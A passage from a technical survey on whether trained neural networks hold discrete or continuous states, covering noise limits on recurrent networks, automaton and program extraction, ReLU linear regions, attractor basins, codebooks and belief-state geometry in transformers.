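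Because the number of states is limited, these networks can recognise only regular languages. Casey also stated this result, but Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* pointed out an error in his proof. The proof assumed that a bounded closed space can contain only finitely many separate regions with an interior. This is false, since infinitely many such intervals (1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on) fit between 0 and 1. The counting argument avoids this problem because the noise has a fixed size, so the regions can't keep shrinking. Casey (1998) acknowledged the error and gave a new proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

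Maass and Orponen's own theorem is more general because it allows the network to make mistakes, as long as its probability of answering correctly stays above one half by some fixed margin. If the noise meets a mild smoothness condition, the language the network recognises must be regular, however weak the noise is. Conversely, they proved that for every regular language, some recurrent network recognises it without errors when the noise is below a certain level. So noise removes the general-purpose computing power that recurrent networks have with infinite precision, but they can still run any finite automaton if the noise is small and bounded.

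Gaussian noise has no upper bound, and occasionally it moves a vector a long way. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with such noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. It can recognise a language L only if

L = E₁ ∪ U\*E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings and U\* is the set of all strings. Apart from a finite list of exceptions, membership must depend only on how a string ends. The strings that end with 0 meet this condition.

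The proof works by showing that noise gradually erases information about earlier symbols. At every step, with probability at least c, the noise moves the vector to a position that doesn't depend on where it was before. Symbols before the last r can therefore change the probability of a "yes" by at most (1 − c)ʳ. If the network is to be right 90 per cent of the time, this probability must differ by at least 0.8 between a string in the language and one outside it. With c = 0.01, (1 − c)ʳ falls below 0.8 at r = 23, so symbols before the last 23 cannot affect the answer. With c at one in a million, the limit is about 223,000 symbols, which would matter in few applications.

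These theorems answer Kolen's objection for networks that run an automaton reliably under noise, but they don't show whether a particular trained network does so. Most networks run in ordinary digital arithmetic, without added noise, and training on short strings does little to make them keep the regions apart on long ones. Omlin and Giles attribute the higher error rates on longer strings to this kind of instability. Recurrent networks can also learn non-regular languages, according to Wiles, Blair and Bodén in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, and no finite automaton can fully describe what such a network has learned.

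### Splitting a cell only after a conflict

The grid method fixes its cells before extraction begins and cannot detect when a cell is too coarse. Methods that first sort a sample of vectors into k clusters have the same weakness. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, started with a single cell and used the network's outputs to decide when to divide it.

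Weiss and colleagues relied on L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question, whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct (and, if not, on which string it fails). A trained network can answer the first kind by classifying the string but can't answer the second, so the researchers compared the automaton proposed by L\* with one they extracted from the network's vectors using the current partition.

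In the earlier example of the language without three consecutive 0s, suppose the strings 0 and 00 lead to vectors in the same cell, but the automaton proposed by L\* puts the strings in different states because it accepts 00 and rejects 000. The program adds another 0 to each string and has the network classify 00 and 000. If the network accepts 000, the proposed automaton is wrong, and L\* receives that string as a counterexample. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the two vectors don't belong in one cell, because adding the same symbol to their strings gives different results.

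The program then uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to fit a curved border around one of the vectors, which adds one cell to the partition. The first split is different and can create up to about a thousand cells, because the program otherwise tended to settle too early on a tiny automaton.

This procedure applies Kolen's definition of a state. It divides a cell only when it has found a string that the network treats differently when started from two of the cell's vectors. The search ends when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

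The results were a large improvement at the time. For each network trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars, a traditional set of small regular languages, the program recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one of the others, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

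Weiss and colleagues also tried the grid method on networks trained on random ten-state automata. Even with only two intervals per unit, it couldn't finish within 1,000 seconds. The incomplete machines often had more than 60,000 states and were usually more than 99 per cent accurate on the strings they covered. But even the smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ cells, so each vector may have had its own cell. In that case the high accuracy doesn't show whether the cells group vectors correctly.

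Unlike Omlin and Giles, Weiss and colleagues scored their automata against the network's answers, so they could find errors in networks that seemed perfect. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the program found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. By the time the extraction ran out of time, L\* had proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

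### From hidden states to programs

Even a correct automaton can be hard to read. To keep a running total, for example, an automaton needs a separate state for every possible total, while a program needs one integer and one line of code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for finding shorter descriptions of this kind. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, turns the network's vectors into bits or integers, and searches for formulas that relate them.

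MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task without errors. Then it changes the coordinates in which the network stores its vector, which leaves the outputs unchanged but can make the numbers much simpler. After that, it tries two kinds of discrete description.

The first thing recovered is a set of bits. When a network had learned to add two binary numbers, 10,000 of its vectors formed four tight clusters, which two bits are enough to label. In the resulting program, one bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. The program does ordinary column addition in base 2. At each step it takes the old carry and the two input digits, and sets the new digit to 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and the new carry to 1 if at least two are.

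The second is a lattice, a regular arrangement of points that can be written as

h = Ak + b,

where h is the vector, k is a list of integers, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all points. In one dimension, suppose a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method can cope with gaps such as the missing 3. Once every vector has its integers or bits, the network's update rule becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce it.

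MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task on which training failed to produce a perfect network, so in the other 30 cases a network had solved the task and the extraction failed. They give two main reasons:

- **Noise and non-linearity.** The vectors are nearly discrete, but a few receive the wrong integer, and then no exact formula fits the table. This happened when the network had to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one.

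- **Continuous computation.** Some networks store information in a quantity that varies continuously. Michaud and colleagues found this in tasks that asked for the most frequent number so far.

MIPS sometimes failed even when a small automaton could do the task. It recovered a program for adding numbers modulo 3 (keeping only the remainder after division by 3), but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, although the task needs only eight states even modulo 8. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were narrow, so better training or a better search for lattices might have fixed some of them.

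The method also settles by convention some choices the network doesn't determine. When there are four clusters, for example, the network doesn't determine which to label 00 and which 01, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of assignments rises to 40,320 with eight clusters and about 2 × 10¹³ with sixteen.

The choice of coordinates matters in the same way. From a network that had learned to add the last five numbers of a list, MIPS produced a clear program that stores the five numbers and adds them. Without the change of coordinates, MIPS produced a program that also gives the right sums, but starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with formulas such as −b + c + 190.

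### Extracted machines and the four tests

None of these methods passes all four tests, and some of the apparent passes are weak.

| Test | Omlin and Giles's grid | Weiss and colleagues' automata | Michaud and colleagues' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | fails: the state gives only a cell | fails: the state gives no vector | approximate pass for lattices, from h = Ak + b |
| Closure | assumed for vectors in the same cell | checked where the search finds a conflict | passes on the available data for the 32 solved tasks |
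| Replacement | fails on some long strings | over 99 per cent agreement in answers when a small automaton exists | answers agree on the test data for the 32 solved tasks |
| Intervention | only swaps of whole vectors | only swaps of whole vectors | only swaps of whole vectors |

In the replacement row, the entries for Weiss and Michaud compare the whole machine with the whole network. This is a weaker test than putting a rebuilt vector into the network at one step and letting the network continue, because a machine can give the right answers through a different computation from the network's.

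The intervention row needs explaining because the extraction methods don't change the network's vectors. Suppose a network has read 00, and we replace its vector with the one it has after reading 1. If it then reads a 0, it must give the same answer as for the string 10, because a recurrent network's later behavior depends only on its current vector and the remaining input. An automaton that predicts the network's answers on ordinary strings will therefore also predict the result of every such swap, so testing the swaps gives us no new information.

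Changing the vector becomes informative when we change only part of it and create a combination that no string produces. In the ticking network, such a change showed that y had no effect on the output. The carry bit of the addition network would be a good target for the same test. If the description is right, moving the vector along the carry direction should change the next digit of the answer but not the current one.

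Extracting an automaton from a transformer is harder. L\* needs only the network's outputs on strings, so it could work on a transformer just as it does on a recurrent network. But the step that splits cells needs a vector of fixed length and one rule for updating it. In a transformer, the computation at each new token can use the vectors of all the tokens before it, so the state to be divided into cells grows with the text. Michaud and colleagues leave extending their method to transformers for future work.

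## Does a network supply its own division into cells?

A network built from rectified linear units divides its own states into cells. Each unit is either on or off, and states that switch on the same units form a cell in which the whole network follows one simple formula. The network's weights set the borders, so the investigator doesn't have to choose them. But two networks that compute the same function can have different borders, and a large network has too many cells to list. Some researchers therefore build networks with only a few cells. Others define cells by the states where a network's activity comes to rest, or by a learned list of vectors.

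### Linear regions

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Inside a network, u is a weighted sum of other numbers plus a constant, such as x + 2y − 3. This unit is on when x + 2y − 3 is positive and off when it is negative, and the line x + 2y − 3 = 0 separates the two cases. As long as no unit switches on or off, each one outputs either 0 or its weighted sum, so the whole network is an affine function, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A set of inputs with the same on/off pattern is called a linear region.

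A layer of n units has 2ⁿ conceivable on/off patterns, but some may never occur. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three units with two inputs can produce at most seven of their eight patterns.

### The tent map as a network

Two ReLUs are enough to compute the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Only the first unit is on when x is below 1/2, so the output is 2x. Both units are on when x is above 1/2, and the output is 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The first unit switches at 0, the edge of the interval, so the only border inside the interval is at 1/2. This border is the fold of the map, and cutting the interval there gives a generating partition.

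We add two more units, + ReLU(x − 0.3) and − ReLU(x − 0.3). They cancel for every x, so the network still computes the tent map. But both switch on at 0.3, so the network now has three linear regions: A from 0 to 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.5, and C from 0.5 to 1.

The new partition is still generating, since merging A and B gives back the old symbols, but it is no longer Markov. The transitions A to C and C to A both occur, yet no run contains ACA. To go from A to C, a run must have a value between 0.25 and 0.3. Its next value is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the one after that is between 0.8 and 1, which is still in C. The minimal predictive machine grows from one state to nine, although the map is the same.

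We could fix this by counting only the borders where the function's slope changes. The slope is 2 on both sides of 0.3, so that border would disappear, and the division would depend only on the function. But the division could still miss the distinction we care about. The ticking network changes the sign of both its numbers at every step. This is a linear operation, so the update has a single region, and every state gets the same symbol even though the output alternates between "tick" and "tock".

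### Too many regions

The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. If 20 successive layers each compute the tent map, the on/off pattern of their 40 units records the first 20 symbols of the run. This gives 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, each less than a millionth of the interval wide. Like exact states, regions this small separate cases that an explanation should group.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) ran into this difficulty in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They proposed linear regions, which they call polytopes, as basic units of explanation in place of single neurons or directions. In image classifiers and language models, they measured how densely the borders lie in different parts of activation space, and found that the density reflects differences in meaning. They also found areas with a single meaning where a direction had several. But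 each of these areas was a group of many regions, and grouping regions requires deciding how similar two on/off patterns must be, which is again a choice of borders.

Many language models have no linear regions, because they use smooth activation functions such as GELU. GELU is real-analytic, and a real-analytic function that is affine on even one small patch is affine everywhere. An investigator could look for patches where the network is nearly affine, but would have to choose the tolerance. Transformers with ReLUs usually lack exact linear regions too, because attention multiplies activations by one another.

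### Almost-linear recurrent networks

One way to keep the number of regions small is to use very few ReLUs. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, introduced recurrent networks with M units, of which only P are ReLUs and the rest are linear. The update rule is

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W φ(zₜ₋₁) + h,

where z is the network's state and φ applies ReLU to the last P numbers and leaves the others alone. Training sets the matrices A and W and the vector h. The network has at most 2ᴾ linear regions, and in region k the rule becomes

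zₜ = (A + W Dₖ) zₜ₋₁ + h,

where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each ReLU that is off and a 1 for every other unit. With 20 units, all of them ReLUs, there could be about a million regions. If only two are ReLUs, there are at most four.

The tent map is a one-unit example. If we write z for x − 1/2, it becomes zₜ = 2zₜ₋₁ − 4·ReLU(zₜ₋₁) + 1/2, with one region on each side of 0.

Brenner and colleagues train these networks on a series of measurements to imitate a physical or biological system. During training, the program overwrites some of the network's numbers with real measurements every 7 to 20 steps, which keeps errors from building up. After training, the network runs without input and follows the same rule at every step, so symbolic dynamics applies to it directly. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, a 2026 paper on training these networks, suggests analysing the sequence of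 regions by how long the network stays in each, how often it switches and how stable each region is.

### What the symbols preserve

Brenner and colleagues state three theorems about the symbols:

- A run converges to a resting state if and only if its symbols eventually stay constant.
- It converges to a cycle of p states if and only if its symbols eventually repeat every p steps.
- It does neither if and only if its symbols never settle into a repeating pattern.

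The theorems assume that no run goes off to infinity and that no region's matrix A + W Dₖ has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. They do not cover states on a border between regions.

To see why the first theorem holds, suppose the symbol stays constant from some step on. A single affine rule then applies at every later step, stretching some directions and shrinking the others. Any distance from the rule's resting point along a stretching direction would grow without limit, which the first assumption rules out. The state can therefore differ from the resting point only along shrinking directions, so the run converges to that point.

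The theorem about cycles needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one stated. Take the one-unit network

zₜ = −2zₜ₋₁ + 2.5·ReLU(zₜ₋₁) − 1,

which has slope −2 below 0 and slope 0.5 above it. The run 0.2, −0.9, 0.8, −0.6 then returns to 0.2, so it is a cycle of four states. Its symbols only alternate between the two regions, so they repeat every two steps. Neither slope has size 1, but their product does, and the product is the slope over two steps. The condition on eigenvalues therefore has to hold for products of the matrices along a cycle as well. A trained network is very unlikely to violate it exactly, so the gap matters little in practice.

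A more important limit is that the symbols show what kind of long-run behaviour a run has without identifying its state. Many runs can approach the same resting state through the same regions, and their symbols are then identical forever. Brenner and colleagues say that a Markov partition, which by their definition must also identify the state, would be ideal but might be too fine-grained. The theorems are also about the trained network, so whether the system that produced the measurements behaves the same way depends on how well the network imitates it.

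### Weather, heartbeats and brain scans

For two standard chaotic systems, the smallest adequate networks divided the space in ways that mathematicians had already worked out by hand. The Lorenz system, the simplified convection model, traces two lobes. Two ReLUs were enough to reproduce its overall shape, and the network used three of the four regions they create. Two of these regions contain unstable spirals, one for each lobe. The third lies between the lobes and sends runs to one or the other. The Rössler system needed one ReLU and two regions. Runs spiral outwards in one region until they cross into the other, which returns them after about half a turn.

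Each system's transition graph was identical across 20 training runs, and the regions covered nearly the same parts of the activity. Ordinary networks with ReLUs throughout divided the space differently each time. This suggests that the arbitrary borders come mostly from spare units like the cancelling pair in the tent map network. The transition graph may still contain little information. For the Rössler system, each of the two regions has arrows to itself and to the other, so the graph allows every sequence of regions.

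Networks with fewer regions also reproduced the system's geometry less accurately. With ten ReLUs, the match to the Rössler system's shape was almost perfect, and the network visited 45 of 1,024 possible regions, four of which covered 80 per cent of the data. Restricting the number of ReLUs did not in itself reduce accuracy much. Brenner and colleagues compared their networks with seven other methods on a measure of mismatch between real and generated states, where lower is better. On the Lorenz system, their networks scored 0.34, behind the best of the other methods at 0.24. On heartbeat recordings, they had the lowest mismatch, 3.0 against 4.3 for the next best.

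For the heartbeats, two ReLUs and three regions were again enough. One region covered rising activity, one covered falling activity, and one covered the Q wave, a small dip at the start of the heartbeat's main spike. The Q wave consistently had its own region across successful training runs.

The evidence from brain scans is weaker. Volunteers in a scanner alternated between three tasks and a period of rest and instructions, and networks with two ReLUs modelled the recordings. The networks' four regions matched the four stages at 78 per cent of time points on average, using the best pairing of regions with stages. But these networks couldn't reproduce the long-term activity on their own, so they were reset to the measurements every seven steps. The two ReLUs were also trained to help predict the stage. Nothing in the training favoured borders in those particular places, as Brenner and colleagues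 point out, but the network still had information about the stages that a scan alone would not supply.

They also leave open how to choose P in general. They suggest the point where adding ReLUs stops improving the imitation, but they cannot confirm that the resulting description of real data is minimal.

### Removing redundant regions

Training a very small network directly often fails, even when a network of that size could perform the task. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) start with a larger almost-linear network and remove borders by turning ReLUs into linear units, which merges the regions on either side. They then retrain the reduced network with the larger one as its teacher.

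In a region with the rule z → Fz + h, a resting state must satisfy z = Fz + h. This equation has exactly one solution unless F has an eigenvalue of 1. Apart from that case, each region contains at most one resting state, so a system with Q resting states needs at least Q regions. Since P ReLUs give at most 2ᴾ regions, five resting states require at least three ReLUs.

The tent map has resting states at 0 and 2/3, so it needs at least two regions. In the network with the cancelling pair, A contains 0, C contains 2/3 and B contains neither. If we make both cancelling units linear, they still cancel, and A and B merge. We cannot remove the border at 1/2, because the rule does not allow both resting states in one region.

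Tamura and Tanaka tried their method on chaotic systems with five to nine resting states and on memory tasks, in which a network must hold two or three separate values until new pulses overwrite them. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that produced a minimal network.

| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23 | 82 |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3 | 49 |
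| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3 | 8 |
| Dadras system | 0 | 15 |
| 2-bit memory | 48 | 92 |
| 3-bit memory | 29 | 78 |

The right number of regions doesn't guarantee the right dynamics. In the retrained networks for the Dadras system, only 22 per cent of the resting states were correctly placed, though the larger networks had already misplaced some of them. That system also needed a sixth region, which had no resting state, so a region can be necessary even if the rule does not protect it.

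The minimal division is also not always unique. In Tamura and Tanaka's illustration, a network with three resting states can be reduced to three regions by making either units 1 and 4 or units 1 and 3 linear. Retraining can change the transitions again, as it did for some of the Chua networks. The smaller division then describes a new network that imitates the same system, while the original network still has its redundant borders.

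### Attractor basins

Networks that settle into resting states can also be divided into cells by their basins. The basin of a resting state is the set of all states from which the network ends up there. Basins can cut across linear regions or contain several of them. For example, a network that multiplies negative numbers by 0.5 and positive numbers by 0.25 has two linear regions but only one basin, since every run approaches 0. Basins also exist for smooth activation functions. The tent map can't be divided this way, because its runs move away from both resting states.

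Without noise or other disturbances, a network's run never leaves its basin, so the symbol stays constant and the closure test is easy to pass. The useful information is which basin the run started in. Casey's theorem requires a network that runs an automaton reliably to keep its states apart under small disturbances, and basins are one way to do this.

In *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (2023), Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a network to settle near points that stand for short strings of tokens. An encoder turns an input, such as a picture of a coloured shape, into a vector. The network then moves this vector in 20 small, partly random steps, and a decoder turns the result into tokens. The tokens mean nothing at first, and training alternates between choosing strings for the inputs and adjusting what the strings stand for.

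Nam and colleagues checked for basins by starting the network at one of these points, pushing it in a random direction and letting it run. It usually came back after a small push, but if the push was larger than a critical size, it tended to settle near the point for another string.

With the pictures, however, the network often ended up closer to a different string's point even without a push. The two strings typically described similar colours, shapes, sizes and positions, so Nam and colleagues concluded that synonyms share a basin. If so, the token strings divide the space more finely than the basins do.

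This network lost little information by making its vectors discrete when the data were simple. Nam and colleagues gave it 128-bit strings and compared how many bits a decoder could recover from the vector before and after it settled. Each additional lost bit was about half as likely as the one before, so the average loss was about one bit. On pictures, the network performed about as well on most measures as a model that chooses vectors from a codebook, and better on some combinations of features not seen in training.

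The training that produced these basins presupposed symbols, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, and they fixed the number of tokens and the maximum string length in advance. Their network shows that continuous dynamics can implement a discrete code, but it is not evidence that networks trained without such a code develop one.

### Codebooks

A codebook's cells show different things about a network depending on whether later layers receive the nearest entry or the original vector. Suppose a codebook for one number has the entries 0 and 1. If the network replaces 0.8 and 0.9 with 1, later layers cannot distinguish them. But if an investigator only labels them both 1, the network still computes with 0.8 and 0.9.

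In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) continued training existing language models with a bottleneck at each layer that replaces activations with the sum of a few codebook entries. They report only a modest loss of performance. They could also change what a model wrote about by switching on entries associated with a topic. In a small model trained on sequences from a finite-state machine, switching on the entry for a state made the model continue the sequence as if the machine were in that state.

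The replacement test is easy to pass because the later layers already receive these entries as part of the computation. But the continued training changed the model, so the codebook describes the new model. Someone who wants to explain the original model would have to show separately that it makes the same distinctions.

Liu fitted the eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2 after training, and it didn't reduce the model's performance because the model never used the entries. The model's accuracy on motion recognition therefore doesn't show that eight cells are enough. To test that, an investigator would have to feed the entries to the later stages in place of the original vectors and measure how much accuracy remains.

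## Do trained networks hold states that finitely many symbols cannot capture?

Transformers trained on certain simple random sources learn to represent probabilities that can take infinitely many values. With only finitely many symbols, some values that require different predictions would share a symbol. These states are still partly discrete, because each value is the probability of one of a few named possibilities. Language models also arrange weekdays, numbers and character counts along curves, but there is weaker evidence that the points between the named values on these curves mean anything.

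### Belief states

A machine prints one letter at a time and is always in one of three hidden states. Each state is matched to a letter: A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3. At each step, the machine first stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter matched to its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. Such a machine is called a hidden Markov model, and this one belongs to a family named Mess3.

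Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state but can keep a probability for each one. These three numbers form the belief state. When the letter x appears, the belief state η changes to

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1),

where η is a row of three probabilities, the entry of Tₓ in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i moves to state j and prints x, and 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the three numbers in the numerator.

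Before any letter appears, each state has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the second letter is B.

1. **Allow for the hidden move.** State 1 gets 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725. States 2 and 3 get 0.11375 each.

2. **Multiply by the probability that each state prints B.** These probabilities are 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, and the products are 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.

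3. **Divide by the sum, 0.1632.** The new belief state is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

The earlier letters have no further use. The belief state alone gives the probability of every possible continuation.

### Why three hidden states can need infinitely many belief states

Suppose the machine prints only A's. The probability that it is in state 1 is 0.85 after one A, then 0.975, 0.988 and 0.989, and keeps rising towards a limit of about 0.9893 without reaching it. Each additional A therefore produces a new belief state, which gives a different prediction. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.674 after one A, 0.756 after two and 0.765 after three. Merging any two of these belief states would make some prediction worse, so the minimal predictive machine has infinitely many states, although the machine that prints the letters has three.

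Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, explain when this happens. In some sources, the current state and the printed letter together determine the next state. An observer who learns the state once can follow it from then on, so finitely many predictive states are enough. In Mess3, the same letter can accompany a move to any of the three states, so the uncertainty never disappears. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe an uncountable infinity of belief states as the normal result for such sources and trace the discovery to David Blackwell in the 1950s.

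There are exceptions. If the machine moves to each state with probability 1/3 wherever it is, the belief state depends only on the latest letter, so only three belief states occur. If every state prints all three letters equally often, the letters carry no information about the state, and the belief state never changes. Jurgens and Crutchfield also describe a two-state source with infinitely many belief states that all give the same prediction, because its output is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. An infinite set of belief states therefore rules out a finite predictor only if the states give different predictions.

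### How many cells a given accuracy needs

A belief state made of three probabilities that add up to 1 is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. To get finitely many symbols, we can divide the triangle into small squares with sides of length ε and assign one symbol to each square. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) shows that the number of squares containing belief states grows like (1/ε)ᴰ, where D is the box-counting dimension, a measure of how thoroughly the belief states fill the triangle. Replacing belief states with squares loses some information about the future. This error shrinks at least roughly in proportion to ε, so the number of squares needed grows no faster than (1/error)ᴰ.

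For two Mess3 sources that print the preferred letter with probability 0.6, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated D at about 1.8 and 1.9. The source described above prints it with probability 0.85, but its belief states also lie in a flat triangle, so its D can't exceed 2. The table gives the factor by which the number of cells grows under this scaling rule.

| Permitted error | D = 1.8 | D = 1.9 | D = 2 |
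|---|---|---|---|
| half as large | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| a tenth as large | 63 | 79 | 100 |
| a thousandth as large | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Storing the label takes little memory, since a millionfold increase in cells adds only about 20 bits. But the transition table needs a row for every cell, whereas the update rule for the three probabilities is exact and fits on one line.

### The fractal in a small transformer

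Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside a transformer. Their network had four layers and read at most ten letters. Its residual stream, the running activation vector to which each layer adds its result, had 64 numbers. They trained the network to predict the next letter in fresh strings from the Mess3 source worked through above, and never showed it the source's hidden states.

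After training, they ran the network on every possible input and calculated the correct belief state for each. Then they used least squares to find the matrix W and the vector c for which

b ≈ Wa + c

fits best, where a is the activation vector and b the belief state. The belief states of this source form a fractal in the triangle, with smaller copies of a pattern inside larger ones. The fit found a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the last layer's vectors formed nearly the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

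A flexible enough fit can find almost any shape in high-dimensional data, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. They fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they paired the vectors with belief states at random, the fit put every point near the centre of the triangle, because the average is the best guess when the vectors carry no information about the belief states. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

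Even with these controls, a network that held only next-letter probabilities would pass the Mess3 test, because linear formulas convert belief states into those probabilities and back. Shai and colleagues addressed this with a source that prints two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between the network's representations of these states correlated closely with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where R² is the fraction of variance explained) but only weakly with distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31).

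For this second source, the whole belief state appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers. An investigator who looked at only one layer would have concluded that the network lacked it. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a linear representation.

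The Mess3 network didn't need infinitely many states, because it could read only 88,572 different strings of one to ten letters. The source has infinitely many belief states, and the network holds a finite sample of them. Rounding and noise also limit how many states any network can distinguish, as they did for recurrent networks running automata. The result is still evidence against describing the network as a small automaton, because its vectors distinguish belief states that only a large number of cells would separate.

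### How attention builds the fractal

Shai and colleagues showed that belief states are present in the network but did not test whether it calculates them by Bayesian updating. Exact Bayesian updating processes the letters one at a time, whereas a transformer's attention reads all earlier positions at once and adds up information from them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 calculate belief states under this constraint.

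They found that each earlier letter adds a correction towards the state that prefers it, and that this correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. In the example above, x is 0.05, so the multiplier is 0.85. For the string AB, the A adds 0.439 to state 1 and subtracts 0.220 from each of the others, while the B adds 0.517 to state 2 and subtracts 0.258 from each of the others. Applying these corrections to the initial thirds gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145. The last value can't be a probability because it is negative. The exact probabilities were 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

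The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched such sums and differed visibly from the true belief states. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed it into the correct shape. Someone measuring the network halfway through the layer would therefore have found continuous quantities that track the hidden states but are not probabilities.

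### Belief states in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* whether ordinary language models do the same with a new source given in the prompt. They gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear fit on the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

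Part of that accuracy is misleading, because strings in which each letter depended at most on the one before it also gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four families of sources. For two families, however, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so those probabilities can't fully explain the accuracy.

The interventions are stronger evidence. At the last ten positions, Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with the corresponding part for a different string. The model's prediction then matched the new belief state better than the old one, and at some layers it was about as accurate as the unmodified model's prediction. Inserting unrelated belief states did not have this effect. But since the belief state includes the next-letter probabilities, changing those alone might have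 been enough to produce it. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

The models' output needs much less precision than the fractal suggests. For a typical source in each family, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters. With a two-letter alphabet, five letters give 32 cells. Balcells and colleagues stress that equal accuracy doesn't imply the same mechanism. But it does mean that the case for a continuous state depends on the activations rather than on how well the model predicts.

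*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the finding to two sources that influence each other. It trained a transformer on both and recovered a separate belief state for each, with an R² of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid eight states in text that reads like ordinary prose. A model trained on that text tracked their probabilities, though with more noise than an ideal observer. Real language would need far more hidden states than a model's vectors have dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect any belief states in a model of real language to be compressed. How they would be compressed is unknown.

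### The weekday circle

Unlike belief states, which are continuous by definition, weekdays are discrete. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models nevertheless arrange weekdays and months in calendar order around circles. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The circle appeared at many layers but not all. When they moved a model's internal state to a different day's position on the circle, the model's answer shifted towards the one that fits the new day. The same held for months.

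Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position towards the previous day, and late times shift it towards the next. This suggested that the arc between Monday and Tuesday might represent the hours between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average vectors for the seven days and moved the activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Moving the activation at a late layer changed the output more gradually, because little computation remains after that point to sharpen the difference. This explains why earlier work had found gradual changes.

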